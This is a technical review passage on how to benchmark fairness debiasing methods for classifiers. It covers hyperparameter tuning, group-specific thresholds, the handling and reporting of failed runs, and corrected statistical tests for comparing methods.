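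The team concludes in the abstract that the high variability in earlier studies is "often an artifact of a lack of hyperparameter tuning", but in the results section they write only that it "might be" one. The experiment supports only the weaker claim, because it covers one small dataset and each test set has only 200 people. About 31% of the borrowers are recorded as women and 70% as good credit risks, so a typical test set contains roughly 43 women and 97 men who are good risks. If the true positive rate is 0.80 for both groups, the equal opportunity difference has a standard error of about 0.07, however well the researcher tunes the model. The team also didn't test whether tuning made the order of the methods more stable.

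Data preparation can also put one kind of model at a disadvantage. On Ricci, a dataset of 118 firefighters and their promotion exams, logistic regression often classified fewer than half of the people correctly when the features were not rescaled. Decision trees did equally well with and without scaling. A comparison without scaling would therefore penalise every debiasing method paired with logistic regression. But not every preparation choice matters. On Adult, including the 2,399 records with missing values did not significantly change the ratio between the groups' selection rates.

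The unmitigated baseline also needs tuning. Defrance and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rashidul Islam and colleagues, who found that sensible tuning alone could make a model fairer without reducing its performance. If researchers tune only the debiased models, the debiasing method gets credit for improvements that came from tuning.

### The case for group-specific thresholds

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that one method generally wins, at least for equalized odds. They recommend taking the most accurate model available and choosing a separate cut-off for each group, the post-processing method that Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Many later papers reported improvements on it, but Cruz and Hardt identify two common errors in such comparisons.

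One error is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually set post-processing to make the groups' rates exactly equal, while most other methods leave part of the gap, which tends to cost less accuracy. Suppose a lender's model sorts 200 applicants by score:

| Score | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
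| 0.9 | 27 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| below 0.1 | 2 | 23 | 2 | 63 |

If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.6, 168 of the 200 decisions are correct, or 84%. The true positive rate is 42/50 = 0.84 in group A and 12/20 = 0.60 in group B, so the equal opportunity difference is 0.24. The lender can reduce this gap with the least loss of accuracy by refusing some of the 25 applicants in group A who score 0.6. If it approves five of them at random, the expected gap is zero and the expected accuracy is 82%. If it approves 15 at random, the expected gap is 0.12 and the expected accuracy is 83%.

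Now suppose that an in-processing method reaches 82.5% accuracy with a gap of 0.12:

| Method | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In-processing method | 0.12 | 82.5% |
| Group-specific thresholds, exact equality | 0.00 | 82.0% |
| Group-specific thresholds, same gap as the in-processing method | 0.12 | 83.0% |

The in-processing method is half a point more accurate than thresholds set for exact equality, but half a point less accurate than thresholds that allow the same gap between groups as it does. Popular software packages lacked an efficient way to compare methods at the same gap for equalized odds, so Cruz and Hardt published a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap.

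The other error is to give the methods different base models. If the in-processing method had reached 83.5%, its lead might have come from its debiasing or from a better base model. The FairGround experiments by Simson and colleagues have this problem because they compare adversarial debiasing of a neural network with methods built on logistic regression.

The accuracy lost to debiasing can depend heavily on the base model. When Narla applied group-specific thresholds to law-school data, the demographic parity difference fell by 96–97% with all three kinds of model, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points with gradient boosting, 14.8 with logistic regression and only 1.0 with a random forest. These losses also include the effect of switching the cut-off objective to balanced accuracy.

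Cruz and Hardt account for differences between base models with a step they call unprocessing. For a model *f*, let π*r*(*f*) be the classifier with the group-specific cut-offs that minimise error while keeping the equalized odds difference at or below *r*. Post-processing uses a small *r*, while unprocessing sets *r* to infinity, so the cut-offs minimise error with no limit on the equalized odds difference. Unprocessing a debiased model shows how accurate its underlying scores are.

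Suppose unprocessing raises the in-processing method's accuracy from 83.5% to 85%, compared with 84% for the lender's original model. The in-processing method then has better scores, so its lead over thresholds applied to the original model is weak evidence that it has a better way of reducing the gap. To test that, the researcher applies group-specific thresholds to the better scores and compares the result with the in-processing method's own decisions at the same gap.

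Cruz and Hardt ran this comparison on five Folktables tasks and on MEPS, a survey of medical spending, with race as the protected attribute. They combined four kinds of model with five debiasing methods wherever the software allowed, for 20 pairings, including the models with no debiasing. They trained each pairing with 50 random hyperparameter settings, which made 1,000 models per dataset. Repeating the Folktables experiments with two racial groups instead of four brought the total to 11,000 models.

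For each dataset, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the one with the highest accuracy. They then computed that model's best group-specific cut-offs for permitted gaps spaced 0.01 apart, and evaluated the resulting versions on the test data alongside the 1,000 original models. On every dataset, the post-processed versions of this single model matched or beat all the others at every level of equalized odds difference, within 95% confidence intervals.

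Other debiasing methods can still be useful despite this result. In the main Folktables experiments, the most accurate model on every task used gradient boosting, but on three of the five tasks it also used a debiasing method, which was Correlation Remover (a pre-processing method) on two tasks and grid search on the third. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods produced more accurate scores. Following their procedure fully therefore means including such methods in the search for the best model, although grid search and exponentiated gradient took ten to a hundred times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

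Theory gives a reason to expect this outcome. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to optimal, applying group-specific thresholds to them produces a classifier that is close to optimal under equalized odds. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tabular datasets. The proof relies on a particular measure of error, and Blake Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in 2017 where post-processing is not optimal. Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models.

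### How far the result extends

Chen and colleagues found that Learning Fair Representations ranked above equalized odds post-processing on three of the four fairness measures. This doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the ranks compare fairness gaps without matching accuracy, and a method could rank higher by giving up more accuracy.

ABCFair provides a more direct test because it includes Cruz and Hardt's software, under the name Error Parity. Defrance and colleagues set several limits on unfairness and reported each method's best performance within each limit. On a Folktables task about public health insurance, they measured demographic parity for several protected attributes separately. Of the ten methods, only Error Parity and exponentiated gradient met the strictest limit, with 77.5% and 49.6% accuracy respectively. The unmitigated model reached 78.8%.

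The result reversed when they evaluated scores instead of decisions. Error Parity's AUC was at most about 70%, while a method that adds a fairness penalty during training matched the 81% of the model without debiasing. The thresholds are therefore a poor choice for a loan officer who works from the scores.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support parts of the claim in other settings. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a finished model's predictions. Its trade-off was nearly identical to that of adversarial debiasing on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, two of which Cruz and Hardt left out because of their known faults. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests methods on synthetic tabular data generated under a formal privacy guarantee. Post-processing reduced group gaps the most for a given level of performance,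 and did so more reliably than pre- and in-processing. The post-processing methods still differed, with reject option classification giving the most consistent improvement and calibrated equalized odds the least predictable results.

Combining two kinds of debiasing doesn't seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained a model with an in-processing method until it reached a set level of fairness, then applied post-processing. On two tabular datasets, with equalized odds as the target, the combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

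The most serious practical limit is that the thresholds require each person's group at the moment of decision. Most post-processing methods share this requirement, according to a table in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025). Among the few that don't is a method by Ruicheng Xian and Han Zhao, which works with any model and can target demographic parity or equalized odds. These methods have to rely on information about the group in the other features. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) derives the best possible rule for doing so. For equal opportunity, the rule makes only a small adjustment near the decision boundary if a person's features predict their group poorly. Cruz and Hardt's result may therefore not hold for a user who cannot supply the group.

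Access to the attribute may also give thresholds an advantage over methods that use it only in training. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) examines this possibility on the Adult dataset, where decision rules applied to logistic regression scores clearly beat the Pareto front of PF-SMG, an in-processing algorithm. The researchers attribute the difference to PF-SMG's limitations, not to their rules' use of the attribute, but the comparison covers only one in-processing algorithm and one dataset.

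Thresholds may also require random decisions. In the lending example, 25 people in group A have the same score, and 15 of them are chosen at random to get a loan. More finely graded scores would avoid this, but exact equalized odds often requires randomness anyway. Allowing a small gap can remove that need. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, the best solution with a permitted gap of 0.05 used no randomness.

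Thresholds can also close a gap without helping anyone. In the example, group B receives no additional loans, and some people in group A who would have repaid are refused. Evaluators who measure only accuracy and the gap between groups will miss this.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) shows that harm to smaller groups can be hard to measure fairly. It compares accuracy for the worst-off combination of protected attributes before and after debiasing. Threshold optimisation reduced this accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. Much of the 13.3-point drop reflects a difference in objective, because the thresholds were set to maximise balanced accuracy while the other methods used their default cut-offs. The same change of objective may help explain why, in Narla's study, predicted default rates on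 consumer loans rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, an even larger rise than on agricultural loans.

Finally, Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, and only on fairly large tabular datasets, not images or text. The smallest dataset, MEPS, has about 49,000 records and gave the least certain results. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had an equalized odds difference below 0.1 on four of the five Folktables tasks, which left little room for any method to stand out.

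Within these limits, the evidence is strong enough to recommend that someone with a large tabular dataset, an equalized odds target and permission to use the protected attribute in decisions start with group-specific thresholds, and choose a more complicated method only if it performs better at the same equalized odds gap. For other fairness measures and kinds of data, there is no comparable evidence that any one method is generally best.

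### A fair tuning protocol

A researcher can avoid the errors described above by following the same procedure for every method, including the unmitigated baseline:

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test parts, and use the same division for all methods. Compute feature scaling and replacements for missing values from the training part alone.
2. Pair every pre- and post-processing method with the same set of base models. If an in-processing method trains its own kind of model, add an undebiased model of that kind and apply group-specific thresholds to the in-processing method's scores as well.
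3. Give each pairing the same number of random draws from its hyperparameters and control parameter. Cruz and Hardt used 50.
4. Choose the cut-offs of all models for the same objective, such as accuracy or balanced accuracy.
5. Set one or more limits on the fairness gap before looking at any results, for example 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. For each method and limit, select the most accurate model that meets the limit on the validation data.
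6. Evaluate only the selected models on the test data, and report both their accuracy and their gap.

The number of draws matters because every extra draw is another chance of a lucky result. Suppose that all of a method's settings are equally good and that chance gives their validation accuracy a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 50 draws will look about 0.045 better than the average, and the best of five only about 0.023 better. Evaluating on separate test data removes this false gain but not the real advantage of a wider search, so the search budgets must also be equal. The same number of draws can take much more computation for one method than for another, so the researcher should report training time too. If computing time is the main constraint, giving each method the same number of hours makes more sense.

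A model can meet the limit on the validation data and exceed it on the test data. With 50 repayers in the smaller group and a standard error of about 0.06, a model with a validation gap of 0.05 could have a true gap above 0.10. Selection makes this worse, because it favours models whose gaps look small by chance. Cruz and Hardt could use the same validation data to select a model and set its cut-offs because they had at least 10,000 validation records. On a dataset the size of German Credit, the researcher should instead repeat the whole procedure on many splits and report how often each method exceeds the limit on the test data.

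Some methods will not meet a strict fairness limit at any of the settings tried. Defrance and colleagues leave the result blank in such cases, which prevents a method from winning on accuracy at a level of fairness it didn't reach. A blank shows only that none of the settings tried met the limit, so the researcher should check whether a stronger setting of the control parameter would meet it before ruling the method out.

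## Runs that fail: non-convergence, collapsed predictions and timeouts

A missed fairness target should be recorded separately from a failed run, because it still leaves the user with a model to deploy if the remaining gap is acceptable. Across five datasets, *Reranking individuals* (2024) found that debiasing methods missed their fairness target in the large majority of cases, and that only post-processing methods usually reached it. Counting every missed target as a failed run would therefore leave few results to rank.

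Failed runs come about in five main ways:

| Kind of failure | What the researcher sees | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-convergence | The training loss swings, rises or stops being a number | A learning rate that is too high, unscaled features, or two training goals that conflict |
| Collapse | Nearly everyone gets the same prediction | A fairness setting that is too strong, or a representation that makes everyone look alike |
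| Impossible limits | The solver finds no solution | Fairness limits that conflict for this data and model |
| Memory error | The program crashes | A large dataset, or too many runs on one computer at once |
| Timeout | There is no result by the deadline | A slow method, a slow program or a short deadline |

Non-convergence can be easy to miss among thousands of runs because many programs stop after a fixed number of steps and return the latest model with only a warning. That model may still be usable. To check, a researcher can double the number of steps and see whether accuracy and the fairness gap change. A poor learning rate or batch size can also prevent convergence, so it is worth trying other values before rejecting the method.

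### Collapsed models look perfectly fair

A collapsed model can come first in a fairness ranking, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction has demographic parity and equalized odds differences of zero. The collapse may not show up in the model's accuracy. In the stroke data that Criscuolo and colleagues used, only about 5% of people had a stroke, so a model that predicts no stroke for anyone is about 95% accurate.

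Balanced accuracy reveals collapsed predictions because it is exactly 0.5 for any model that gives everyone the same prediction. A model that approves three applicants out of 10,000 is hardly more useful, so the researcher also needs a rule for near-collapse, such as a minimum balanced accuracy of 0.55. The researcher should set this rule before seeing any results.

Simson and colleagues report that Learning Fair Representations sometimes did not converge and sometimes collapsed the labels, which made it unusable in some scenarios. The method predicts labels from each person's memberships in a few prototypes, so if everyone has similar memberships, their scores are similar too. If all the scores lie between 0.20 and 0.35 and the cut-off is 0.5, every record in the new training data gets the unfavourable label, and a classifier trained on that data has no favourable examples to learn from.

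The same collapse can count as a failure for one method and a success for another. Scikit-learn's logistic regression, which Simson and colleagues paired with the pre-processing methods, stops with an error if all the training labels are the same. An in-processing method that predicts the same label for everyone may run without an error and get a perfect fairness score. Researchers should therefore apply the same test for collapse to every method's predictions.

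### Limits that no model can meet

A collapsed model can meet even the strictest limit on demographic parity or equalized odds, but it can still fail other measures, such as predictive parity. Predictive parity requires that people who get the favourable prediction are equally likely to have the favourable outcome in each group. If the lender in the earlier example approves everyone, 50% of the approved applicants in group A repay and 20% in group B, a gap of 0.30.

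In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) tried to keep three gaps within 0.05 at once: the equal opportunity difference, the gap in predictive parity and the gap in the false omission rate (the share of people with an unfavourable prediction who deserved a favourable one). They often found that no decision rule based on their model's scores met all three limits.

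They raised the limits to 0.10 and let their program loosen them further where necessary. On Folktables income data with five groups, the program had to loosen them in 66% of runs, though the average increase was only about 4%. With two groups it never had to. In the five-group case, meeting the limits lowered accuracy from 78% to 57% and doubled the demographic parity difference, which had no limit, from 0.24 to 0.48.

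Impossible limits can also contribute to a timeout. The program had to repeat its search each time it loosened the limits, and the longest run, on data from about 1.6 million people, took around an hour. A researcher with a 30-minute deadline would have recorded the method as slow and might never have learned that the limits were part of the cause.

A solver can fail when a problem has too many constraints. *Randomized Feasibility Methods for Constrained Optimization with Adaptive Step Sizes* (2026) describes a test on logistic regression with 10,000 artificial records, ten groups and 3,000 fairness constraints. IPOPT, a standard solver, often crashed or did not finish in a reasonable time. The researchers needed its solution as a reference, so they reduced the number of constraints to 1,000, which IPOPT handled in about 77 seconds. The reported run times therefore come from a problem small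 enough for IPOPT to solve and do not reflect its failures on the larger one.

### Why constrained training of neural networks has no guarantee

Logistic regression is a comparatively easy case, because its loss has a single valley. Neural networks are harder. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, study training that keeps the groups' losses close together. With two groups, the task is to

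minimise the average loss, subject to |average loss in A − average loss in B| ≤ *δ*.

Training uses small batches, so the algorithm has to estimate the gap from a few people. If a batch contains 16 people from each group and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated gap has a standard error of √(0.25/16 + 0.25/16), or about 0.18. With a limit *δ* of 0.05, the estimate will often exceed the limit when the true gap doesn't. The loss of a neural network also has many local minima, and training can end in a poor one. Many networks also have points where the slope changes abruptly, while most convergence proofs assume that it changes gradually.

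Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed recent algorithms and found only three that allow for both noisy estimates of the constraint and limits of the form "no more than *δ*". Each has a proof of convergence, but the proofs rely on assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet:

| Algorithm | How it handles the limit | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Ghost | solves a small optimisation problem to choose each step | the slopes of the loss and the constraint change gradually |
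| SSL-ALM | penalises violations and adjusts the penalty during training | the slope of the loss changes gradually, and the constraint is linear |
| Stochastic Switching Subgradient | reduces the loss if the estimated gap is within a tolerance, and otherwise reduces the gap | neither the loss nor the constraint has a kink shaped like an upside-down V |

They conclude that no existing algorithm has a guarantee for the general problem. But when they ran these three algorithms and a simpler version of SSL-ALM ten times each on income data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with race as the protected attribute, all four to some extent reduced the loss and met the constraint on the training data.

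The results on test data were more mixed. SSL-ALM improved the average score on their equalized odds measure from 0.155 with ordinary training to 0.108, but the error rate rose from 20.9% to 22.3%. Stochastic Ghost improved the score to 0.123, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.059, compared with 0.015 for ordinary training. Stochastic Switching Subgradient met the constraint best during training, but its score of 0.168 was slightly worse than ordinary training's. This can happen because the constraint limits the gap in loss, not the gaps in true and false positive rates. A run can therefore converge and meet its constraint without making the model fairer by the user's measure.

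More encouragingly, *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) found that on Adult and a law-school dataset, constrained training consistently met its fairness thresholds with little loss of accuracy, while training with a fairness penalty gave unpredictable results. For a related problem, *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* presents an algorithm that works on small batches and provably converges. But it adds a fairness penalty to the loss instead of enforcing a limit on the fairness gap, so it can converge without bringing the gap below a value chosen in advance.

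### Memory errors and timeouts in FairGround

Simson and colleagues chart how often each method ended in a practical error or a timeout, but they give no percentages in the text. Their total of 5,440 models covers every combination of scenario, method and seed, so it must include the failed runs. They don't explain how failed runs affected the rankings.

They ran the experiments as four consecutive jobs, and each later job repeated runs that had ended in an error:

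| Job | Computer | Runs at once | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 processor cores, 512 GB of memory | many | 11 hours |
| Second and third | 96 processor cores, 1 TB of memory | 5 | at most 2.5 hours |
| Fourth | 96 processor cores, 1 TB of memory | 5 | at most 5 hours |

Running fewer experiments at once gives each one more memory. If the first job ran one experiment per core, each had about 6.7 GB. FairGround's largest dataset has more than 3.2 million records. With 100 columns after encoding, one copy would take about 2.6 GB, so a method that made three copies would run out of memory and crash. In the later jobs, each experiment had about 200 GB. A run that crashed in the first job but succeeded in a later one would have failed because too many experiments were sharing the memory, which is no reason to reject the method.

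Whether a run times out depends on the method, its implementation and the time limit. A run that needs four hours will exceed a 2.5-hour limit but not a five-hour one. A faster implementation of the same method might finish in one hour and meet both limits. Implementation can also affect convergence. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) cites a case in which the same method had different rates of non-convergence in the statistics packages R and SAS.

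Papers also need to specify what a time limit covers. Simson and colleagues don't make clear whether their 2.5-hour limit applied to each experiment or to the whole job. If it applied to the whole job, an experiment that started late may have had only a few minutes to run, and its timeout would be very weak evidence about the method.

### How run time grows with rows and columns

In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) measured how much time debiasing adds to ordinary logistic regression. They ran 18 variants of 13 methods on the Adult dataset, first increasing the number of records from 100 to 31,000 and then the number of columns from two to ten.

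Post-processing methods were generally the fastest. They scaled well with the number of records, and extra columns did not affect their run time because they use only a finished model's predictions. In-processing methods slowed down more with added records than with added columns, although the difference was not sharp. Pre-processing methods slowed down more with added columns, and the run time of several appeared to grow exponentially with the number of columns.

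Runtimes varied widely within each type of method. The Disparate Impact Remover and a method from the 2012 paper that introduced reweighing were at least as fast as post-processing. Optimized pre-processing was slow and became much slower with more columns. Several methods that try to remove the causal effect of the protected attribute were also slow, though one of them became faster with more columns because it had fewer constraints to satisfy.

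These growth patterns matter when a researcher moves from a small benchmark to a large dataset. Take a method that needs one minute for 31,000 records and ten columns:

| Change in the data | Assumed growth in run time | New run time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million records | in proportion to the number of records | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 3.2 million records | with the square of the number of records | 7.4 days |
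| 20 columns | doubles with each extra column | 17 hours |

Only the first of these runs would finish within five hours. The calculation is illustrative, because Islam and colleagues tested at most ten columns, on one dataset and a computer with 8 GB of memory. FairGround includes medical-spending datasets with more than 1,800 columns before encoding, so a quick trial on Adult is a poor guide to whether a method will finish on them. Timing the method on increasingly large samples of the actual data is a better guide, for example with 1%, 3% and 10% of the records and then with more of the columns.

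### How to score a failed run

Suppose we compare three debiasing methods on ten scenarios. Method A has the smallest fairness gap on six of them, followed by B and then C. On each of the other four, A fails, B has a gap of 0.05 and C has a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the unmitigated baseline.

There are several ways to score A's failures, and they change the winner:

| Treatment of A's failures | Mean rank of A | Mean rank of B | Mean rank of C |
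|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the four scenarios | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Count each failure as last place | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Give A the baseline's gap | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Leaving out the four scenarios shows which method is best where all of them work. That is useful for someone who already knows that A runs on their data. It can also mislead, because failures are rarely random. If A fails on small datasets, the comparison covers only large ones. Leaving out scenarios also discards a lot of data when there are many methods. If seven methods each fail independently on a random 10% of scenarios, all seven succeed on only about 48%.

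Some researchers instead average each method over the runs it completed. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that this can favour a method that fails on the hardest data, because the other methods' averages still include those cases.

Counting a failure as last place shows which method performs best overall if having no model is as bad as having the least fair one. The penalty grows with the number of methods compared. Adding seven methods that rank below every successful run of A, B and C would raise A's mean rank to 4.6 and leave B's at 1.6, although neither A nor B had changed.

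Giving A the baseline's gap shows what happens if the user falls back on the ordinary model whenever A fails. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* notes that this kind of replacement can mimic what people do in practice. A comes first again in the table, because C is worse than no debiasing on the four scenarios. But ranks don't show the size of the gaps. If A's gap on the other six scenarios is 0.04 and B's is 0.06, B has the smaller average gap over all ten, at 0.056 compared with 0.064 for A. Anyone using this convention should report the average gaps as well as the ranks, and should also use the baseline's accuracy for the failed runs.

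The fallback can also be another debiasing method. If the user switches to B whenever A fails, the average gap is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.05)/10 = 0.044, lower than for either method alone. This works only if the user can recognise a failure before deployment. A crash is easy to recognise, but detecting collapsed predictions requires a test.

A method may also fail with some seeds and succeed with others in the same scenario. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) discusses several ways to fill in the missing scores, including the worst possible value, the average of the successful runs, the score of random guessing, and a weighted mix of the last two that gets worse as the method fails more often. The score of random guessing is a reasonable penalty for accuracy, but not for fairness. A coin flip that approves 50% of every group has an expected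 demographic parity difference of zero, so using its score would reward a method for failing.

The best convention for scoring failed runs depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a method for a single dataset should first check whether it runs on that dataset. For a default to use across many datasets, failures should usually be scored by the fallback that would actually be used. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* recommends reporting results under several conventions. If the same method wins under all of them, the way failures are scored doesn't affect the choice.

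### What to report about failures

Researchers often don't report failed runs or how they handled them. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* reviewed 482 studies that compared statistical methods on simulated data. Only 23% mentioned missing results, 19% reported how often they occurred, and 14% described how the researchers had handled them. A study that doesn't mention failures may have had none, or it may have left them out of the averages.

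A comparison of debiasing methods should report:

- the number of runs attempted and the number that failed, for each method and cause, with the scenarios in which they failed;
- the rules for recognising non-convergence and collapse;
- the time limit, and whether it applied to each run or to a whole job;
- the processors and memory, and how many runs shared them;
- the number of retries and what changed between them;
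- the version of every library that contains a debiasing method or a solver;
- how failed runs entered the averages and rankings.

For method A, with five seeds in each of ten scenarios, the first item might read, "50 runs attempted, 30 usable; 12 predicted one class for everyone, 5 exceeded the 2.5-hour limit, and 3 ran out of memory." This is much more useful than a failure rate of 40%, because the eight timeouts and memory errors might disappear on a larger computer, while the 12 collapsed runs would probably need different settings.

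Retries can hide an unreliable method. If a method fails with 30% of seeds and the researcher allows three attempts with a new seed each time, only about 3% of runs will still count as failures. Repeating a run with the same seed and more memory doesn't have this effect. The researcher should report the failure rate both after the first attempt and after all retries.

Version numbers matter because an update can fix or break a method. Simson and colleagues give the versions of Python and R they used, but not the version of AIF360, which supplied all seven debiasing methods. Someone rerunning the experiments with another version might find different failures and could not easily tell whether the AIF360 version or the computer caused them.

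## Testing whether one method is better than another

After the researcher scores every run, including the failed ones, one method will have the smallest average fairness gap. The researcher then has to test whether that method would still be ahead if the experiment were repeated. On a single dataset, the evidence comes from repeated splits of the same records. Comparisons across many datasets require different tests, because the evidence is how consistently one method beats another.

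### Paired differences on one dataset

Every method should have the same tuning budget and run on the same splits, because some splits produce larger gaps than others whatever the method. Suppose methods V and W each have a gap with a standard deviation of 0.06 across splits. The difference between the two gaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.085 if they varied independently, but only 0.03 if they had a correlation of 0.875. A paired test uses these differences, one for each split. Because extra seeds don't add new people, a researcher who runs several seeds per split should average over them before testing.

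Suppose we now use ten random splits, each with 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing. V's gap is smaller than W's by 0.025 on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. An ordinary paired t-test divides the average by 0.03/√10, which gives *t* = 2.6. With ten splits, anything above 2.26 counts as significant at the 5% level, so V appears to be better.

This test assumes that the ten differences are independent, but any two of the training sets share about 70% of their records, and the test sets overlap too. The ten results therefore agree with one another more than results from ten fresh samples would. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (journal version 2003), worked out how much this matters. If *J* results have variance σ² and correlation *ρ*, then:

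- the variance of their average is σ² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*J*];
- the variance that the researcher sees among them, *S*², is only σ² × (1 − *ρ*) on average;
- the variance of the average is therefore about *S*² × [1/*J* + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)].

The ordinary test leaves out the last term. The correlation is hard to estimate, so Nadeau and Bengio set it equal to the share of records used for testing, which is 0.3 here. The missing term then becomes the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set:

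*t* = average difference / [*S* × √(1/*J* + *n*test/*n*train)] = 0.025 / [0.03 × √(0.10 + 0.43)] ≈ 1.1

| Test | Standard error | *t* | *p*-value | 95% interval for V's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paired t-test | 0.009 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 0.004 to 0.046 |
| Corrected test | 0.022 | 1.1 | 0.28 | −0.024 to 0.074 |

The researcher needs data on more people, because more splits would not make the result significant. With 100 splits and the same average and standard deviation, the ordinary *t* would rise to 8.3, but the corrected *t* would reach only 1.3 and could not go higher however many splits were added.

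Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by drawing 500 samples of 300 records from a large letter-recognition dataset and comparing two classifiers on each. They set the tests to give false alarms 10% of the time. The uncorrected test gave false alarms far more often, while the corrected test's rate was usually close to 10% or slightly below. They also found little benefit in using more than 15 splits.

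The correction is only approximate for fairness gaps. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for averages over individuals, such as the error rate, whereas a fairness gap is the absolute difference between two group averages. Using it is still much safer than making no correction. The researcher should also save the signed gaps to catch reversals like method R's in the lending example.

*Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples* documents the free R package correctR, which applies the correction to random splits and to cross-validation, for two models at a time. The test compares training procedures. Someone choosing between two finished models should instead draw bootstrap samples of the test records and compute both models' gaps on each sample.

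### The probability that two methods are practically equivalent

A *p*-value of 0.28 can mean that V and W hardly differ or that the data are too limited or noisy to reveal a difference, so it doesn't show that they are equally good. To separate these cases, the researcher decides what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.01, and then calculates the probability that the true difference lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

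In the example, a simple Bayesian version of the corrected test represents V's advantage as a t distribution centred on 0.025 with a scale of 0.022. This gives a probability of about 75% that V is better by more than 0.01, 18% that the two are practically equivalent (within 0.01 of each other), and 7% that W is better by more than 0.01. If the methods need similar computation and data, V is the sensible choice even though its lead is not significant. If V needs much more computation or a protected attribute that is hard to collect, a 75% probability may not be enough to justify choosing it.

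Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, extend this idea to accuracy and fairness together. They start from each group's confusion matrix and add one to each of its four counts to represent having no prior opinion. In the lending example, group B's counts of 14, 6, 8 and 72 become 15, 7, 9 and 73. A computer then draws thousands of sets of four probabilities compatible with these counts from a Dirichlet distribution. Under this model, the true positive rate in group B, measured as 0.70, could plausibly be from about 0.48 to 0.85. The computer uses each set of probabilities to draw a new confusion matrix of the same size, then calculates accuracy and the fairness gap. Doing this for two methods gives the probability that one is better on both measures, that each is better on one, or that both differences are within the margin.

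On the Adult dataset, a support vector machine without debiasing had an accuracy of 0.84 and an equal opportunity difference of 0.07, compared with 0.83 and 0.09 for FERM, an in-processing method. With a margin of 0.01 on each measure, Barrainkua and colleagues estimated only a 0.41 probability that the support vector machine was better on both, and a 0.20 probability that the two methods were practically equivalent. These probabilities apply to results on another test set of the same size, because the procedure draws new confusion matrices. Leaving out that step gives the probability that one method is truly better, which is usually more decisive.

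### Why cross-validation does not settle the order

In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, so every person serves as a test case once. The average result still depends on how the data are divided. Barrainkua and colleagues repeated the procedure 10,000 times on German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, changing only which of the 1,000 borrowers went into each part. The equal opportunity difference varied more than accuracy did, and group-specific thresholds were the least stable of the methods. Two researchers who use the same data and methods but divide the data differently can therefore rank the methods differently.

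The results from the ten folds are also correlated, so Barrainkua and colleagues add up the ten confusion matrices and divide the total by 1 + 9*ρ*, where *ρ* is again the correlation between results. With the usual value of 0.1, the 1,000 borrowers count as only 526. But using the same value for every method understates the uncertainty for unstable ones. For logistic regression with group-specific thresholds, a region meant to hold 95% of the probability contained only 90% of the repeated cross-validation results. Estimating the correlation separately for each method raised this to 99%. All these repetitions reuse the same borrowers, so the check doesn't show that the regions would be right for new borrowers.

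In one comparison on this dataset, FERM did better than a support vector machine with group-specific thresholds on both accuracy (0.73 against 0.71) and equal opportunity difference (0.05 against 0.11). The estimated probability that FERM is better on both measures was 0.305, and the probability that it is worse on both was 0.157. The paper gives 0.325 for each of the two mixed outcomes, where FERM is better on one measure and worse on the other. The four probabilities add up to 1.11, so at least one must be wrong, but all of them are far too low to show that either method is better.

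### Fixed thresholds and small groups

Many audits call a model unfair if its gap exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, regardless of the size of the group. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult, and compared the selection rate of each combination of race, age and sex with that of everyone else. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the threshold in roughly half of the splits. A debiasing method could therefore pass or fail such an audit because of the split alone.

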